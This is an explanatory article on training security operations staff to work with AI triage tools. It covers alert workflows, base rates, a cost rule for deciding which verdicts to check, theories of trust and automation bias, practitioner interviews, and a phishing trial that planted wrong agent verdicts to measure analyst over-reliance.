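# Training people for AI-enabled cyber defence: skills, exercises and operator trust in automated recommendations

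## Security operations, automated support and the meaning of trust

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, in-house or contracted, that monitors an organisation's systems, examines alerts and responds to attacks. Software has long raised and sorted the alerts. Since about 2023, SOCs have also used language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and write prose or code. More recently, they have begun to try AI agents, which carry out several steps by themselves, such as querying logs and drafting a report. These tools produce verdicts, summaries of evidence and proposed actions. The operator, meaning anyone who works with automated support in cyber defence, has to decide which of these outputs to accept, check or override.

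An operator who accepts a wrong verdict from an automated tool may leave an intruder in the network, while one who rejects a correct verdict wastes the time the tool could have saved and may dismiss an attack it had detected. Training for AI-enabled cyber defence tries to make both mistakes rarer, and it has to start from the work operators do.

### One alert, from detection to closure

Suppose a laptop on a university network connects to an internet address known for spreading malicious software. Several tools could detect this. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on the laptop records the programs and commands that the laptop runs, while network detection tools monitor the traffic. Both send their records to a security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs from the whole organisation, compares them with detection rules and produces an alert when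 it finds a match. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), the annual survey of the training provider SANS Institute, 86% of respondents named endpoint alerts as a trigger for a response, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users. A telephone call from the laptop's owner could therefore have started the same case.

An analyst, an operator who examines alerts, now triages the alert, deciding whether it is harmless or needs investigation and when to handle it relative to other alerts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this step from a field study of about fourteen months, during which two doctoral researchers on the project worked as analysts in the SOC of a large university. The analyst looks up the external address in threat intelligence services, which record known malicious addresses and files, then searches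 the SIEM to find which internal address contacted it around the time of the alert. Because networks assign internal addresses to devices temporarily, the analyst uses another tool to find out which device held this one at 10:14, and a device register to find its owner. Each system has its own login and query conventions. Analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs, and only a small part of the time judging whether the intrusion is real.

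Analysts also investigate in different orders. Some research every external address before checking the internal logs. Others identify the machine first and stop once they find an innocent explanation for the traffic, such as a routine software update. If the laptop was fetching an update, the analyst writes down the evidence and closes the ticket (the record of the case).

Suppose instead that the laptop ran an obscured command in PowerShell, the command language built into Windows, a minute before the connection. The case then moves up a tier. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which tier 1 analysts triage alerts, tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for intruders whom no alert has revealed. The tier 2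 analyst works out what the command did and searches for it on other machines. Someone then contains the incident by cutting the laptop off from the network and disabling the owner's account, either by hand or through security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software, which runs prepared sequences of such actions. Staff then remove the malicious program and restore the machine. When the case is closed, the analyst records what happened and who decided what, and may ask the engineers to adjust the detection rule.

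Few alerts get this far. Most are harmless, and they arrive in such numbers that they exhaust analysts, a problem known as alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues report that tired analysts cope by writing rules that suppress whole classes of alert, skimming the queue by severity, and relying too heavily on the severity scores that their tools assign. Analysts therefore relied too heavily on automated output before language models existed.

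### Where automated support enters

Automated support is software that gives a verdict, a summary or a proposed action, or takes the action itself. Its oldest form in the SOC is the classifier, a program that learns from past alerts to score or label new ones. A classifier can filter out alerts that look harmless before anyone sees them, or rank the queue so analysts open the most worrying alerts first. Related software groups alerts from several sensors into a single incident, and would link the laptop's PowerShell command to its suspicious connection four systems away.

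An assistant answers questions. The tier 2 analyst could paste the PowerShell command into a language model, ask what it does, and later have the same model tidy the incident report.

The agent that Banstola and colleagues built also gathers the evidence. Given a ticket number, it retrieves the alert, works out what information is missing, queries the relevant system and repeats the cycle until it can draft a report. It follows the steps that analysts take by hand and presents the evidence in the same form. Its read-only tools can search the logs but cannot change anything in the SOC's systems, so the worst a failed run can do is waste an investigation. The analyst decides what the evidence means and closes the ticket.

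How much a tool may do on its own is a separate matter from what kind of software it is. Three degrees of autonomy cover most products:

| Autonomy | With the laptop, the tool would | The operator's task |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | state that the laptop is probably infected and suggest isolating it | weigh the advice and carry out any action |
| Acts after approval | prepare the isolation and wait for confirmation | judge the proposal before confirming it |
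| Acts and then reports | isolate the laptop and notify the SOC | review the action and reverse it if it was wrong |

The university's agent falls in the top row, although it is sophisticated. A simple filter that suppresses alerts belongs in the bottom row, or below it if it keeps no list of what it removed, because nobody can override a decision they never see. Autonomy can also vary within one SOC. *A Unified Framework for Human–AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) proposes dividing tasks between people and AI according to their complexity and risk, so a tool might close duplicate alerts by itself but need approval before disconnecting a server.

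### What analysts ask of language models

The most detailed record of everyday use comes from eSentire, a firm that monitors other companies' systems around the clock. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3,090 queries that 45 of the firm's analysts sent to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts worked in Ireland and Canada, according to *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a news release from CSIRO, the Australian national science agency, which analysed the data. All were volunteers, and 24 worked in initial triage, the most junior regular post. They used the model through a browser page. It had no access to the internet or the SOC's own systems, and company policy barred analysts from submitting confidential data.

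Three researchers sorted the queries by task. In 31%, analysts wanted help understanding, analysing or writing commands, typically pasting a command line with the words "what does this do". Another 22% involved writing and editing text, and 11% involved code, scripts and search patterns. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Among the 950 queries about commands, 3% did so, and these came from seven analysts. Of all interactions, 41% were a single query, and three quarters of the 532 longer conversations had two or three queries. About 93% of the queries matched at least one item in the NICE Framework, a US catalogue of cybersecurity tasks, knowledge and skills, so the analysts were mostly using the model for their jobs.

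Use varied widely among the 45 analysts. One sent about 600 queries, while 34 were in a low-usage group. The order of the leading tasks stayed the same when Singh and colleagues excluded the heaviest users. Thirteen analysts stopped within a month or two, most without any sign of frustration, though one stopped after two wrong answers in a row. Two others saw apparent errors but continued for months.

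Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and prefer to make the decision themselves. The 4% figure is weaker support for this than it appears. A model that cannot see the logs around an alert is badly placed to give a verdict, so analysts had little reason to ask for one. Replies about commands also often pointed out suspicious behaviour, described the risk and recommended a next step, so an analyst who asked only what a command did could still come away with a view on whether it was malicious. The study covers one company. It did not measure whether the answers were right or whether triage improved, and it does not establish how far analysts relied on the replies.

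Language models and other AI tools have since become common. In Crowley's survey of 444 security staff, 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% worked in a SOC that had made them part of a defined workflow. The other 43% used them outside one, often without an agreed way to validate the output. Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* summarises a separate SANS survey of 536 practitioners, in which 78% of organisations used AI in their cybersecurity strategy in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier. Trust in AI decisions had become the most common barrier to integration, at 40%. SANS Institute also reports that 27% of practitioners in that survey describe their deployment as mature.

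Estimates of agent use vary widely. The research firm Gartner puts stand-alone SOC agents at 1% to 5% market penetration in 2026, compared with 20% to 50% for assistants built into existing products, according to Dropzone AI, a vendor in this market. Yet a Gartner survey quoted in MSSP Alert's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025* (2025) found that 42% of cybersecurity leaders were already piloting or using agents for threat detection and response. Pilots probably explain much of the gap, since an organisation can test an agent for months without giving it routine work. Loose use of the word "agent" may explain some of the rest. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a vendor's survey, notes that some respondents may be misidentifying the types of AI they have. The Hacker News (2026) reports that use of agents in SOCs grew by 118% in a year, but this doesn't show how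 common they are, since the same growth would take a share of 2% to about 4% or a share of 20% to about 44%. Most likely, assistants are common in 2026 and agents are spreading from a small base, with many trials under way.

### Missed attacks, false alarms and the base rate

A tool that sorts alerts can classify a real attack as harmless (a false negative) or a harmless event as an attack (a false positive). How often an operator encounters each error depends on the tool's accuracy and on the base rate, the share of examined items that are malicious.

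In a hypothetical set of 10,000 alerts, 100 come from real attacks, a base rate of 1%. The tool correctly labels 95% of these and 95% of the harmless alerts.

| | Labelled malicious | Labelled benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 95 | 5 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless events | 495 (false positives) | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 alerts that the tool labels malicious, only 95 (16%) are real attacks, so an analyst who opens them will find that about five in six are false alarms. This proportion is easily confused with the false positive rate, which Ndichu and colleagues define as the share of harmless alerts that are labelled malicious. The tool's false positive rate on the same day is 5%.

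Real base rates can be much lower. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, 10,000 alerts contain one attack, and the same tool would also raise about 500 false alarms.

By contrast, only 5 of the 9,410 benign verdicts in the table are wrong, so an analyst who checked them at random would open nearly 1,900 on average for each missed attack. Investigation usually exposes a false positive within minutes, but a false negative stays hidden unless somebody reopens an alert that the tool has cleared or the attacker does something conspicuous. Analysts therefore learn a great deal about a tool's false alarms from ordinary work, but very little about its misses. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 25 interviews, reports that practitioners' worry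 shifts towards misses as SOCs delegate more.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a tool's output will be good, while reliance is what the operator does with that output. The two often go together, but an operator can have one without the other. An analyst with forty alerts left at the end of a shift may accept the verdicts of a tool they distrust. Another analyst may trust the tool completely and still check every verdict because the SOC's procedure requires it.

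Usage records measure reliance, which is only weak evidence of trust. Singh and colleagues saw the same analysts return to GPT-4 month after month and took this as a possible sign of learned trust, which builds through experience, but they could not confirm it because they did not ask the analysts. Banstola and colleagues found that in more than 90% of cases analysts reused the agent's output in their closing reports. This is high reliance, but whether it was appropriate depends on how often the output was right and what the analysts did when it was wrong.

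Calibrated reliance means accepting a tool's output where it tends to be right and checking or overriding it where it tends to be wrong. An analyst whose acceptance rate matches the tool's accuracy may still be poorly calibrated. For example, if 95 of a tool's 100 verdicts are right and an analyst rejects five at random, the analyst will on average accept 4.75 of the five wrong verdicts and reject 4.75 correct ones. To calibrate well, analysts need to know something about the cases in which the tool fails, such as new types of attack or unusual machines, and be able to recognise those cases as they arrive.

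Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than the available evidence warrants. It produces two kinds of error:

- An omission error occurs when the operator fails to act because the tool raised no warning. The tool labels the laptop's connection benign, and the analyst closes the ticket although the PowerShell command is there in the log.
- A commission error occurs when the operator follows a wrong recommendation. The tool reports that a payroll server is stealing data, and the analyst disconnects it although the log shows a scheduled backup.

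Complacency is a lapse in monitoring in which the operator stops checking a tool, or checks it less carefully, because it has usually been right. A complacent analyst never opens the log, whereas an analyst with automation bias may open it, see the command, and discount what it means. Both miss the attack, but they need different remedies. A prompt to look at the evidence may help the complacent analyst, while the other has already looked and needs practice in weighing evidence against a confident verdict. Complacency is understandable at the base rates above, where checking nearly 1,900 benign verdicts would reveal one mistake. Checking every verdict is wasteful but checking none is dangerous, so analysts need to choose carefully which ones to check.

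Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which the operator rejects or ignores sound output. A run of false alarms can understandably cause it. If five in six "malicious" verdicts have been wrong, an analyst may start to dismiss them all on sight, including the correct ones. Training that teaches only suspicion can also lead to under-reliance.

Cyber resilience is an organisation's ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks while essential work continues, whereas the terms above all describe a person and a tool. A resilient university would keep its teaching and payroll systems running while staff isolate the laptop, and would change its detection rules afterwards. It could also carry on when the automated support is unavailable, or when an attacker has found a way to make it produce wrong results.

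### Less time to check

Faster attacks leave defenders less time to check automated recommendations. A World Economic Forum white paper, summarised in Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum report highlights growing role of AI in cybersecurity operations*, warns that attackers already use AI to gain speed and scale. The best public measurements of what AI systems can do unaided come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates that the length of cyber task that leading models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step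 attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation that no model had solved before in three of ten. AISI measures task length by the time a human expert would need, not the time an attack takes, and the simulated networks were small and undefended, with the attacker already inside. Still, the tests show that software can carry out the steps of a long intrusion without a person directing each one. A defender facing such an attack who must consult four systems before judging one alert will feel pressure to accept the tool's recommendation without checking it, or to let the tool act first and review its action later.

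Most studies of people working with automated support used tools older than these models. The eSentire analysts had a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could not look anything up, whereas the agents now on trial search the logs themselves. Newer tools may make fewer or different errors, and they may explain wrong verdicts more persuasively. Any of these differences could change how people rely on them, so an acceptance rate from 2023 cannot be assumed to hold in 2026. Research inside working SOCs is also scarce. Only a small subset of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed drew on production or field evidence. CSIRO has announced a follow-up to the eSentire study that will use two years of data and compare the logs with analysts' accounts of their experience.

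## How operators come to accept, check or override a recommendation

An analyst who receives a benign verdict can accept it and close the ticket, check it against the logs, or override it and escalate the alert. Checking takes time on every alert but helps only when the verdict is wrong and the check reveals the error. Because most alerts in a working SOC are benign, most checks will confirm the verdict.

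### When a check pays

Let q be the chance that the verdict is wrong, r the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss averted by finding it, and c the cost of checking. An analyst who accepts the verdict unchecked faces an expected loss of q × L. One who checks pays c and still faces an expected loss of q × (1 − r) × L, from errors that the check misses. Checking is cheaper on average when

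q × r × L > c

The following example of the rule uses invented figures. A check costs 40 in staff time and finds 80% of errors, and catching a missed attack averts a loss of 20,000. If 1% of benign verdicts are wrong, the average check is worth 0.01 × 0.8 × 20,000 = 160, four times its cost. If 0.1% are wrong, a check is worth 16 on average, less than its cost. The break-even error rate is 0.25%, or one wrong benign verdict in 400.

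Below that rate, reviewing a random sample may be better than checking everything. The sample helps to show whether q has changed, although each check still costs 40 and saves only 16 on average. If the tool's error rate had risen unnoticed from 0.1% to 1%, 200 random checks costing 8,000 would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one error. At the old rate the chance is about 15%, so finding a single error would be a reason to take a larger sample.

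Choosing which verdicts to check works even better. If 1,000 verdicts contain one error on average, and there is an 80% chance that the error is among the 100 verdicts about unfamiliar machines, the error rate in that group is 0.8% and each check there is worth 128. Each check among the other 900 is worth less than 4.

The other terms vary too. An analyst who only rereads the tool's summary is unlikely to find an error, because a wrong summary will usually support the wrong verdict. If r falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the expected benefit of a check is 20 even at an error rate of 1%, and the check is no longer worthwhile. The cost c includes the value of other work the analyst could have done in that time, so it rises with the length of the queue. Checks can also lead analysts to overturn correct verdicts. Where this happens often, the expected loss from those reversals has to be subtracted from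 the benefit of checking.

Under the rule, the analyst should check almost every malicious verdict before acting on it, but only selected benign ones. Among the 10,000 hypothetical alerts above, 5 of the 9,410 benign verdicts were wrong, so checking one returns about 8.50 on the same figures. Of the 590 malicious verdicts, 495 were wrong. If disconnecting a harmless machine costs 500, a check before each disconnection returns about 336.

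### How unequal costs move the threshold

Many tools give a score instead of a verdict, and the operator or the software has to decide how high a score warrants escalation. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, derive the cut-off from the costs of the two possible errors. If p is the probability that an alert is malicious, closing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Escalation is cheaper once p exceeds

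t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed attack and a false alarm do equal harm, the threshold for escalating an alert is a 50% probability that it is malicious. If a missed attack does ten times as much harm, the threshold drops to 1/11, or 9.09%, and the analyst should escalate alerts that are up to ten times likelier to be harmless than malicious.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tried this with two standard classifiers on UNSW-NB15, a public set of labelled network traffic. They compared three rules. The first two applied cut-offs of 50% and 70% to raw scores, and the 70% cut-off represented analysts who act only when the tool looks very confident. The third applied the 9.09% threshold to calibrated scores, adjusted so that a score of 20% should mean roughly a 20% chance of an attack.

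| Rule | Logistic regression: missed attacks | Logistic regression: false alarms | Random forest: missed attacks | Random forest: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Raw score, 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated score, 9.09% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

When each missed attack was counted as ten false alarms, the lower threshold cut the weighted total of errors by 83% for logistic regression and 93% for the random forest. No analyst took part, although Chowdhury and Tanvir present this as evidence for a better analyst interface. The "interfaces" were cut-offs applied by software, and a planned study with 40 participants has yet to be done. They also credit a safety rule that escalates any alert with a calibrated score between 45% and 55%, although every such alert already exceeds the 9.09% threshold. The traffic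 is also unrealistic, because more than half the records in the benchmark's standard test set are attacks. Scores calibrated on such data would greatly overstate the chance that an ordinary alert is an attack.

The threshold is sound, and it also applies to overriding a verdict. Suppose a tool labels an alert benign, and such verdicts are wrong 0.1% of the time. The analyst opens the log and finds an obscured PowerShell command, which appears 100 times as often in missed attacks as in harmless alerts (again an invented figure). The chance of an attack rises from 0.1% to about 9%. If an attack costs 20,000, closing the ticket now carries an expected loss of about 1,800, which would justify a fairly expensive investigation. An analyst who asks only whether the tool is probably right will close the ticket without investigating, because the tool is still more likely to be right than wrong.

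Practitioners weigh the harm from errors in a similar way. A majority of those Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted language models to lean towards false positives and leave the final judgement to people. They disagreed more about automated responses. One analyst argued that wrongly locking an account does little harm because an administrator can unlock it the next day, while delay gives an attacker time. Another considered automated action too risky. Both can be right, since isolating a critical server by mistake does far more harm than locking one account.

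Leaning towards false positives has a drawback that the formula leaves out. In their 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly lead operators to neglect it. Designers often cause this problem by ignoring the base rate when they trade off false alarms against misses. A threshold of 9.09% is optimal only if analysts still investigate alerts as carefully after hundreds of false alarms as they did at the start.

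### Why daily experience calibrates poorly

The checking rule needs a value for q, but analysts can't estimate it well from their own work because they catch too few errors. At 100 verdicts a shift and an error rate of 0.1%, a wrong verdict appears about once every ten shifts. An analyst who checks one verdict in ten at random, and finds 80% of the errors among those, will catch one about every 125 shifts, which is more than half a working year.

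Checking every verdict for a short period may not show whether routine checking is worthwhile. If an analyst checks all 1,000 verdicts over ten shifts and finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, even if the checks were perfect. That is above the break-even rate of 0.25% in the example.

The SOC therefore has to pool checks from many analysts and report the results, to provide what experience does not. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) make a similar recommendation in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, a scoping review, which maps the literature on a subject rather than testing a single hypothesis. They searched four databases and found 699 records, including duplicates, and their review covers 48 articles.

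Two of the requirements that Tilbury and Flowerday propose for SOC tools concern how likely a recommendation is to be wrong. A tool should report its reliability, meaning its accuracy over time, and its confidence in each recommendation. Reliability gives the analyst an average error rate, while confidence could help the analyst choose which verdicts to check, provided the stated confidence is accurate. These requirements are untested design proposals drawn from the literature. *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, another of their articles from the same year, lists appraisal of the automation's performance as one of four conditions for adopting it safely.

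Their companion review, *Humans and Automation* (2024), recommends more automation for well-defined processes and less severe threats, and leaves ambiguous work to analysts. The checking rule supports this because q is probably lower in routine cases and L is lower for minor threats. The weak point is the sorting, since a serious intrusion may first appear as a minor, familiar alert and end up in the part of the queue that gets the least attention.

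### Trust, workload and attention

Operators rarely calculate whether to accept, check or override a recommendation. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) argue that trust takes the place of calculation when automation is too complex to understand fully. By their definition, trust applies only when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They argue that people's beliefs about a tool affect how much they trust it, which in turn affects whether they intend to rely on it. Whether they act on that intention depends on the circumstances.

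Lee and See distinguish what people know about a tool's performance, process and purpose. For a triage tool, performance is its record of right and wrong verdicts, process is how it reaches them (such as which logs it queries), and purpose is what its designers built it to do. A new tool has no local record, so early trust may rest largely on its stated purpose. In one process-control study, operators began with high trust after reading a description of what the automation was for. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile, and an analyst who knows only a tool's success rate may abandon it after one conspicuous mistake.

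A single level of trust in a tool is also too coarse. Lee and See use "resolution" for how closely differences in trust match differences in capability, and "specificity" for whether trust is tied to particular functions and times. If a tool is right about 99.9% of phishing emails but only 90% of PowerShell commands, an analyst who trusts it equally on both will check too many emails and too few commands. Training that only raises or lowers trust in the tool would not help this analyst choose which recommendations to check.

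Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of useful automation "disuse". They use "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard for its effect on the people involved, which can encourage misuse and disuse. An example would be a SOC manager who installs a triage tool, halves the number of analysts and asks the rest to review everything the tool closes. The analysts would miss errors because of conditions the manager had created. According to Parasuraman and Riley, workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and the visibility of its current state all affect how well people monitor it. They add that large differences between individuals make it hard to predict how people will use automation.

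Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argue that complacency arises when several tasks compete for an operator's attention and the operator shifts it from the automated task to the manual ones. In their model, automation bias overlaps with complacency, because an operator who follows a wrong recommendation may also have given too little attention to the evidence against it. They find both problems in experts as well as novices, and conclude that simple practice does not cure complacency.

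All three accounts imply that heavy workload makes uncritical acceptance more likely, though for different reasons. Lee and See treat workload as a constraint that can stop people from acting on their level of trust, so analysts may stop checking during a busy week even though they trust the tool no more than before. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, busy analysts accept recommendations uncritically because their attention is on something else. These reasons call for different remedies. Correcting analysts' beliefs about the tool would do little if they already distrust it and have no time to check, whereas a shorter queue might help at once.

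The accounts differ on how reliability should affect trust. Lee and See regard higher trust in a more reliable tool as appropriate, as long as trust does not exceed the tool's capability. Theories of complacency predict that long reliable service will weaken monitoring, leaving people least prepared when an error occurs. One of Lee and See's examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Both views are compatible with the checking rule, under which analysts should check less as q falls. Analysts are complacent if they check less than the error rate and the stakes warrant, which a missed error alone does not show.

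Personality is a poor predictor of who will check a recommendation. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring potential for complacency detected 53.4% of automation failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers, when the automation's reliability was constant. Lee and See suggest, as a question for further research, that trusting people may adjust better to what a system can do. A SOC that chose reviewers for their low scores on such a questionnaire might therefore pick people who miss more failures.

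### How practitioners explain over-reliance

The theories come largely from aviation, process control and laboratory tasks, but Thurner and colleagues studied people in SOCs. Between January 2025 and April 2026 they interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all with experience of language models, for an average of 79 minutes. Seven were analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or chief information security officers, and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Each participant sketched an ideal workflow that used a language model, then rated the impact and likelihood of five risks the researchers had chosen: hallucinations, bias, model drift (declining performance over time), over-reliance and data leakage. Over-reliance received the highest ratings in almost all interviews, mainly because participants feared it would lead to missed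 attacks.

One manager of an in-house SOC in the United States described how operators could gradually stop checking a language model's output. People use a model in daily life, find that it works and begin to trust it. They then bring it into security operations, where it also works. At some point they skip a review because that is easier, and then they skip another. Eventually the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone having noticed the change.

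No one in this account ever decides to delegate. Each skipped review removes a chance to find an error, so the clean record that seems to justify skipping the next review consists increasingly of verdicts that nobody checked. Thurner and colleagues class the account as something the manager anticipated rather than saw. The manager reported seeing the opposite kind of error, in which a model repeatedly flagged nightly backups as suspicious.

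A few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. Participants named seven human factors behind over-reliance. The right-hand column below relates each factor to the checking rule, which Thurner and colleagues do not use.

| Factor | What participants described | Likely effect in the checking rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts with little domain knowledge trust suggestions more than senior staff do | Lower r: the check finds fewer errors |
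| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently | Lower r |
| Normalisation | Growing trust drifts into uncritical acceptance | q seems lower than it is |
| Time pressure | Busy analysts accept output as a shortcut | Higher c |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhaustion leaves less capacity for critical evaluation | Lower r and higher c |
| Presentation bias | The model gives coherent explanations for wrong answers | q seems lower, and r falls |
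| Identification | Analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with AI | L matters less to the analyst |

Warning analysts that the tool makes mistakes addresses only the factors that distort q. It does not give tired analysts more time or junior analysts more knowledge. Some participants argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that models help junior staff most. One analyst also expected skills to erode until a SOC could no longer work without the model.

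The interview findings are participants' perceptions, not measured effects. The interviews cannot show which of the seven factors matters most or how often analysts accept wrong output. Experiments are needed to measure how often that happens. The researchers named over-reliance as a risk and defined it, which may have made participants think about it more, although many had raised concerns before that stage. Participants may also have overstated how carefully they check output. Most came from Western Europe, and all had volunteered for a study about language models.

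One security engineer doubted that over-reliance would matter if models became good enough never to make mistakes. The invented figures give this some support. A tool that errs in 1% of its verdicts costs 80 per verdict when every verdict is checked, with 40 for the check and 40 in expected losses from errors the check misses. A tool that errs in 0.1% costs 20 per verdict with no checks. But this holds only while errors stay rare in the cases that matter. An attacker who learns which attacks the tool labels benign will use those, and the error rate, q, will rise in exactly the cases that analysts have stopped checking.

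The SOC practitioners described analysts who feel less responsible when they share decisions with AI, which conflicts with older research. In a simulated pasteurisation plant, people could hand control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. Lee and See report that the experimenters explained the results by suggesting that operators may see responsibility as shared when they work with a person, but as their own when they work with a machine. Language models may have changed this, because people can attribute intentions to automation that has human characteristics such as speech, or the practitioners may be wrong about their colleagues. Either way, a SOC can make responsibility clearer by recording which analyst accepted each verdict and what evidence they examined.

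## Experiments on accepting wrong recommendations

Wrong verdicts are rare in daily SOC work and many go unnoticed, so experimenters deliberately insert wrong recommendations, called planted errors. They then compare people who see the wrong recommendation with people who judge the same item without it.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports what appears to be the only published trial of this kind with professional security analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial tested Microsoft's own Phishing Triage Agent. The agent examines emails that employees have reported as suspicious, labels each one malicious or not malicious, and adds a short justification.

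### How the phishing trial worked

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders found that 11 were malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had labelled all 93 correctly, so Bono introduced errors to study. For ten malicious emails, Bono changed the verdict to benign and attached a justification that suited a harmless email of the same type. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 received the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono also changed the verdict on five harmless emails to malicious, and made sure that no justification obviously contradicted its email.

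Each of the 167 analysts, all from outside Microsoft, judged 25 emails. The agent had labelled 23 of these correctly, 4 as malicious and 19 as benign. The other two were the planted errors, one false negative and one false positive. The agent was therefore right in 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign ones, and it caught 80% of the malicious emails. According to Bono, these rates are close to those Microsoft measures internally on large samples.

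Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random:

| Group | Analysts | Order of emails | What analysts saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | The email files only |
| Blind | 59 | The five that the agent labelled malicious came first | The email files only, with no mention of AI |
| Aware | 56 | Same as the blind group | The files, the agent's verdict and justification, and its accuracy rates |

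The files for each email included a screenshot, the text, a list of links, pictures of the linked pages, and any attachments in a safe form. Analysts had to label each email malicious or not malicious, and could not return to an earlier answer. A correct answer scored four points on a malicious email and one point on a harmless one. Anyone who finished in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on their rank for speed multiplied by their rank for accuracy.

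### What analysts did with wrong verdicts

The table shows how often analysts in the aware and control groups misjudged each type of email.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware group wrong | Control group wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Benign (planted error) | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
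| Harmless | Benign | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |

Analysts who saw a wrong benign verdict missed the attack almost three times as often as analysts who saw no verdict. The controls missed 17% of the malicious emails that the agent mislabelled and 18% of those it labelled correctly, so the planted errors did not fall on harder emails. Each analyst met only one planted false negative, so the miss rates represent about 26 of 56 people in the aware group and 9 of 52 controls. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 to 46 percentage points, so the effect is clear but its size is uncertain.

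The verdicts also helped. When the agent correctly called an email harmless, analysts who could see its verdict raised a false alarm 14% of the time, compared with 35% for controls. Accuracy across all 25 emails, calculated from the published percentages, was about 83% for analysts who could see the verdicts and about 68% for controls.

According to Bono's abstract, analysts were "not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". This claim leaves out the benign verdicts, where the harm occurred. Analysts also agreed with more than half of the wrong malicious verdicts. The claim rests on a comparison with the control group, which made the same mistake almost as often without any verdict to copy. With one such email per person, the interval for that difference runs from about −13 to +24 points, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The trial also does not firmly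 establish that analysts treat the two kinds of verdict differently, since a rough test of the gap between the 29-point and 6-point effects gives a p-value of about 0.07.

As further evidence against rubber-stamping, Bono notes that the aware group spent 53% longer on each malicious email than controls did. Queue order could also explain this difference, because the aware group saw most of its malicious emails among the first five, when the task was new, while controls saw theirs anywhere among the 25. Order may also have contributed to the missed attacks, because the planted false negative always came sixth or later for the aware group. The blind group had the same order without the verdicts, so comparing it with the other groups could separate the effects of order and verdicts, but Bono breaks down errors and times only for the aware and control groups.

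The planted errors were artificial, which could bias the result in either direction. An agent's real mistakes are probably more common on emails that people also find difficult, so reviewers might catch fewer of them. But a real mistake may come with a justification that visibly contradicts the email, which would make it easier to catch. Analysts received no feedback and saw one error of each kind, so the trial cannot show whether people become more careful after they discover a mistake. It lasted about an hour, too short to show the gradual loss of vigilance that a SOC manager described to Thurner and colleagues. Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the outcome and tested the agent before its general release. Bono removed 13 people who scored below 40% and states that this did not change the qualitative results.

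### How much of the acceptance was reasonable

The 46% figure does not show how many analysts had automation bias, because accepting a benign verdict may have been reasonable. The scoring penalised a missed malicious email four times as heavily as a false alarm. The threshold formula in the previous section therefore gives a probability of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, above which an analyst should call an email malicious. Bono had told the aware group that 95% of benign verdicts were correct, so an email with a benign verdict had a 5% chance of being malicious, which is below that threshold.

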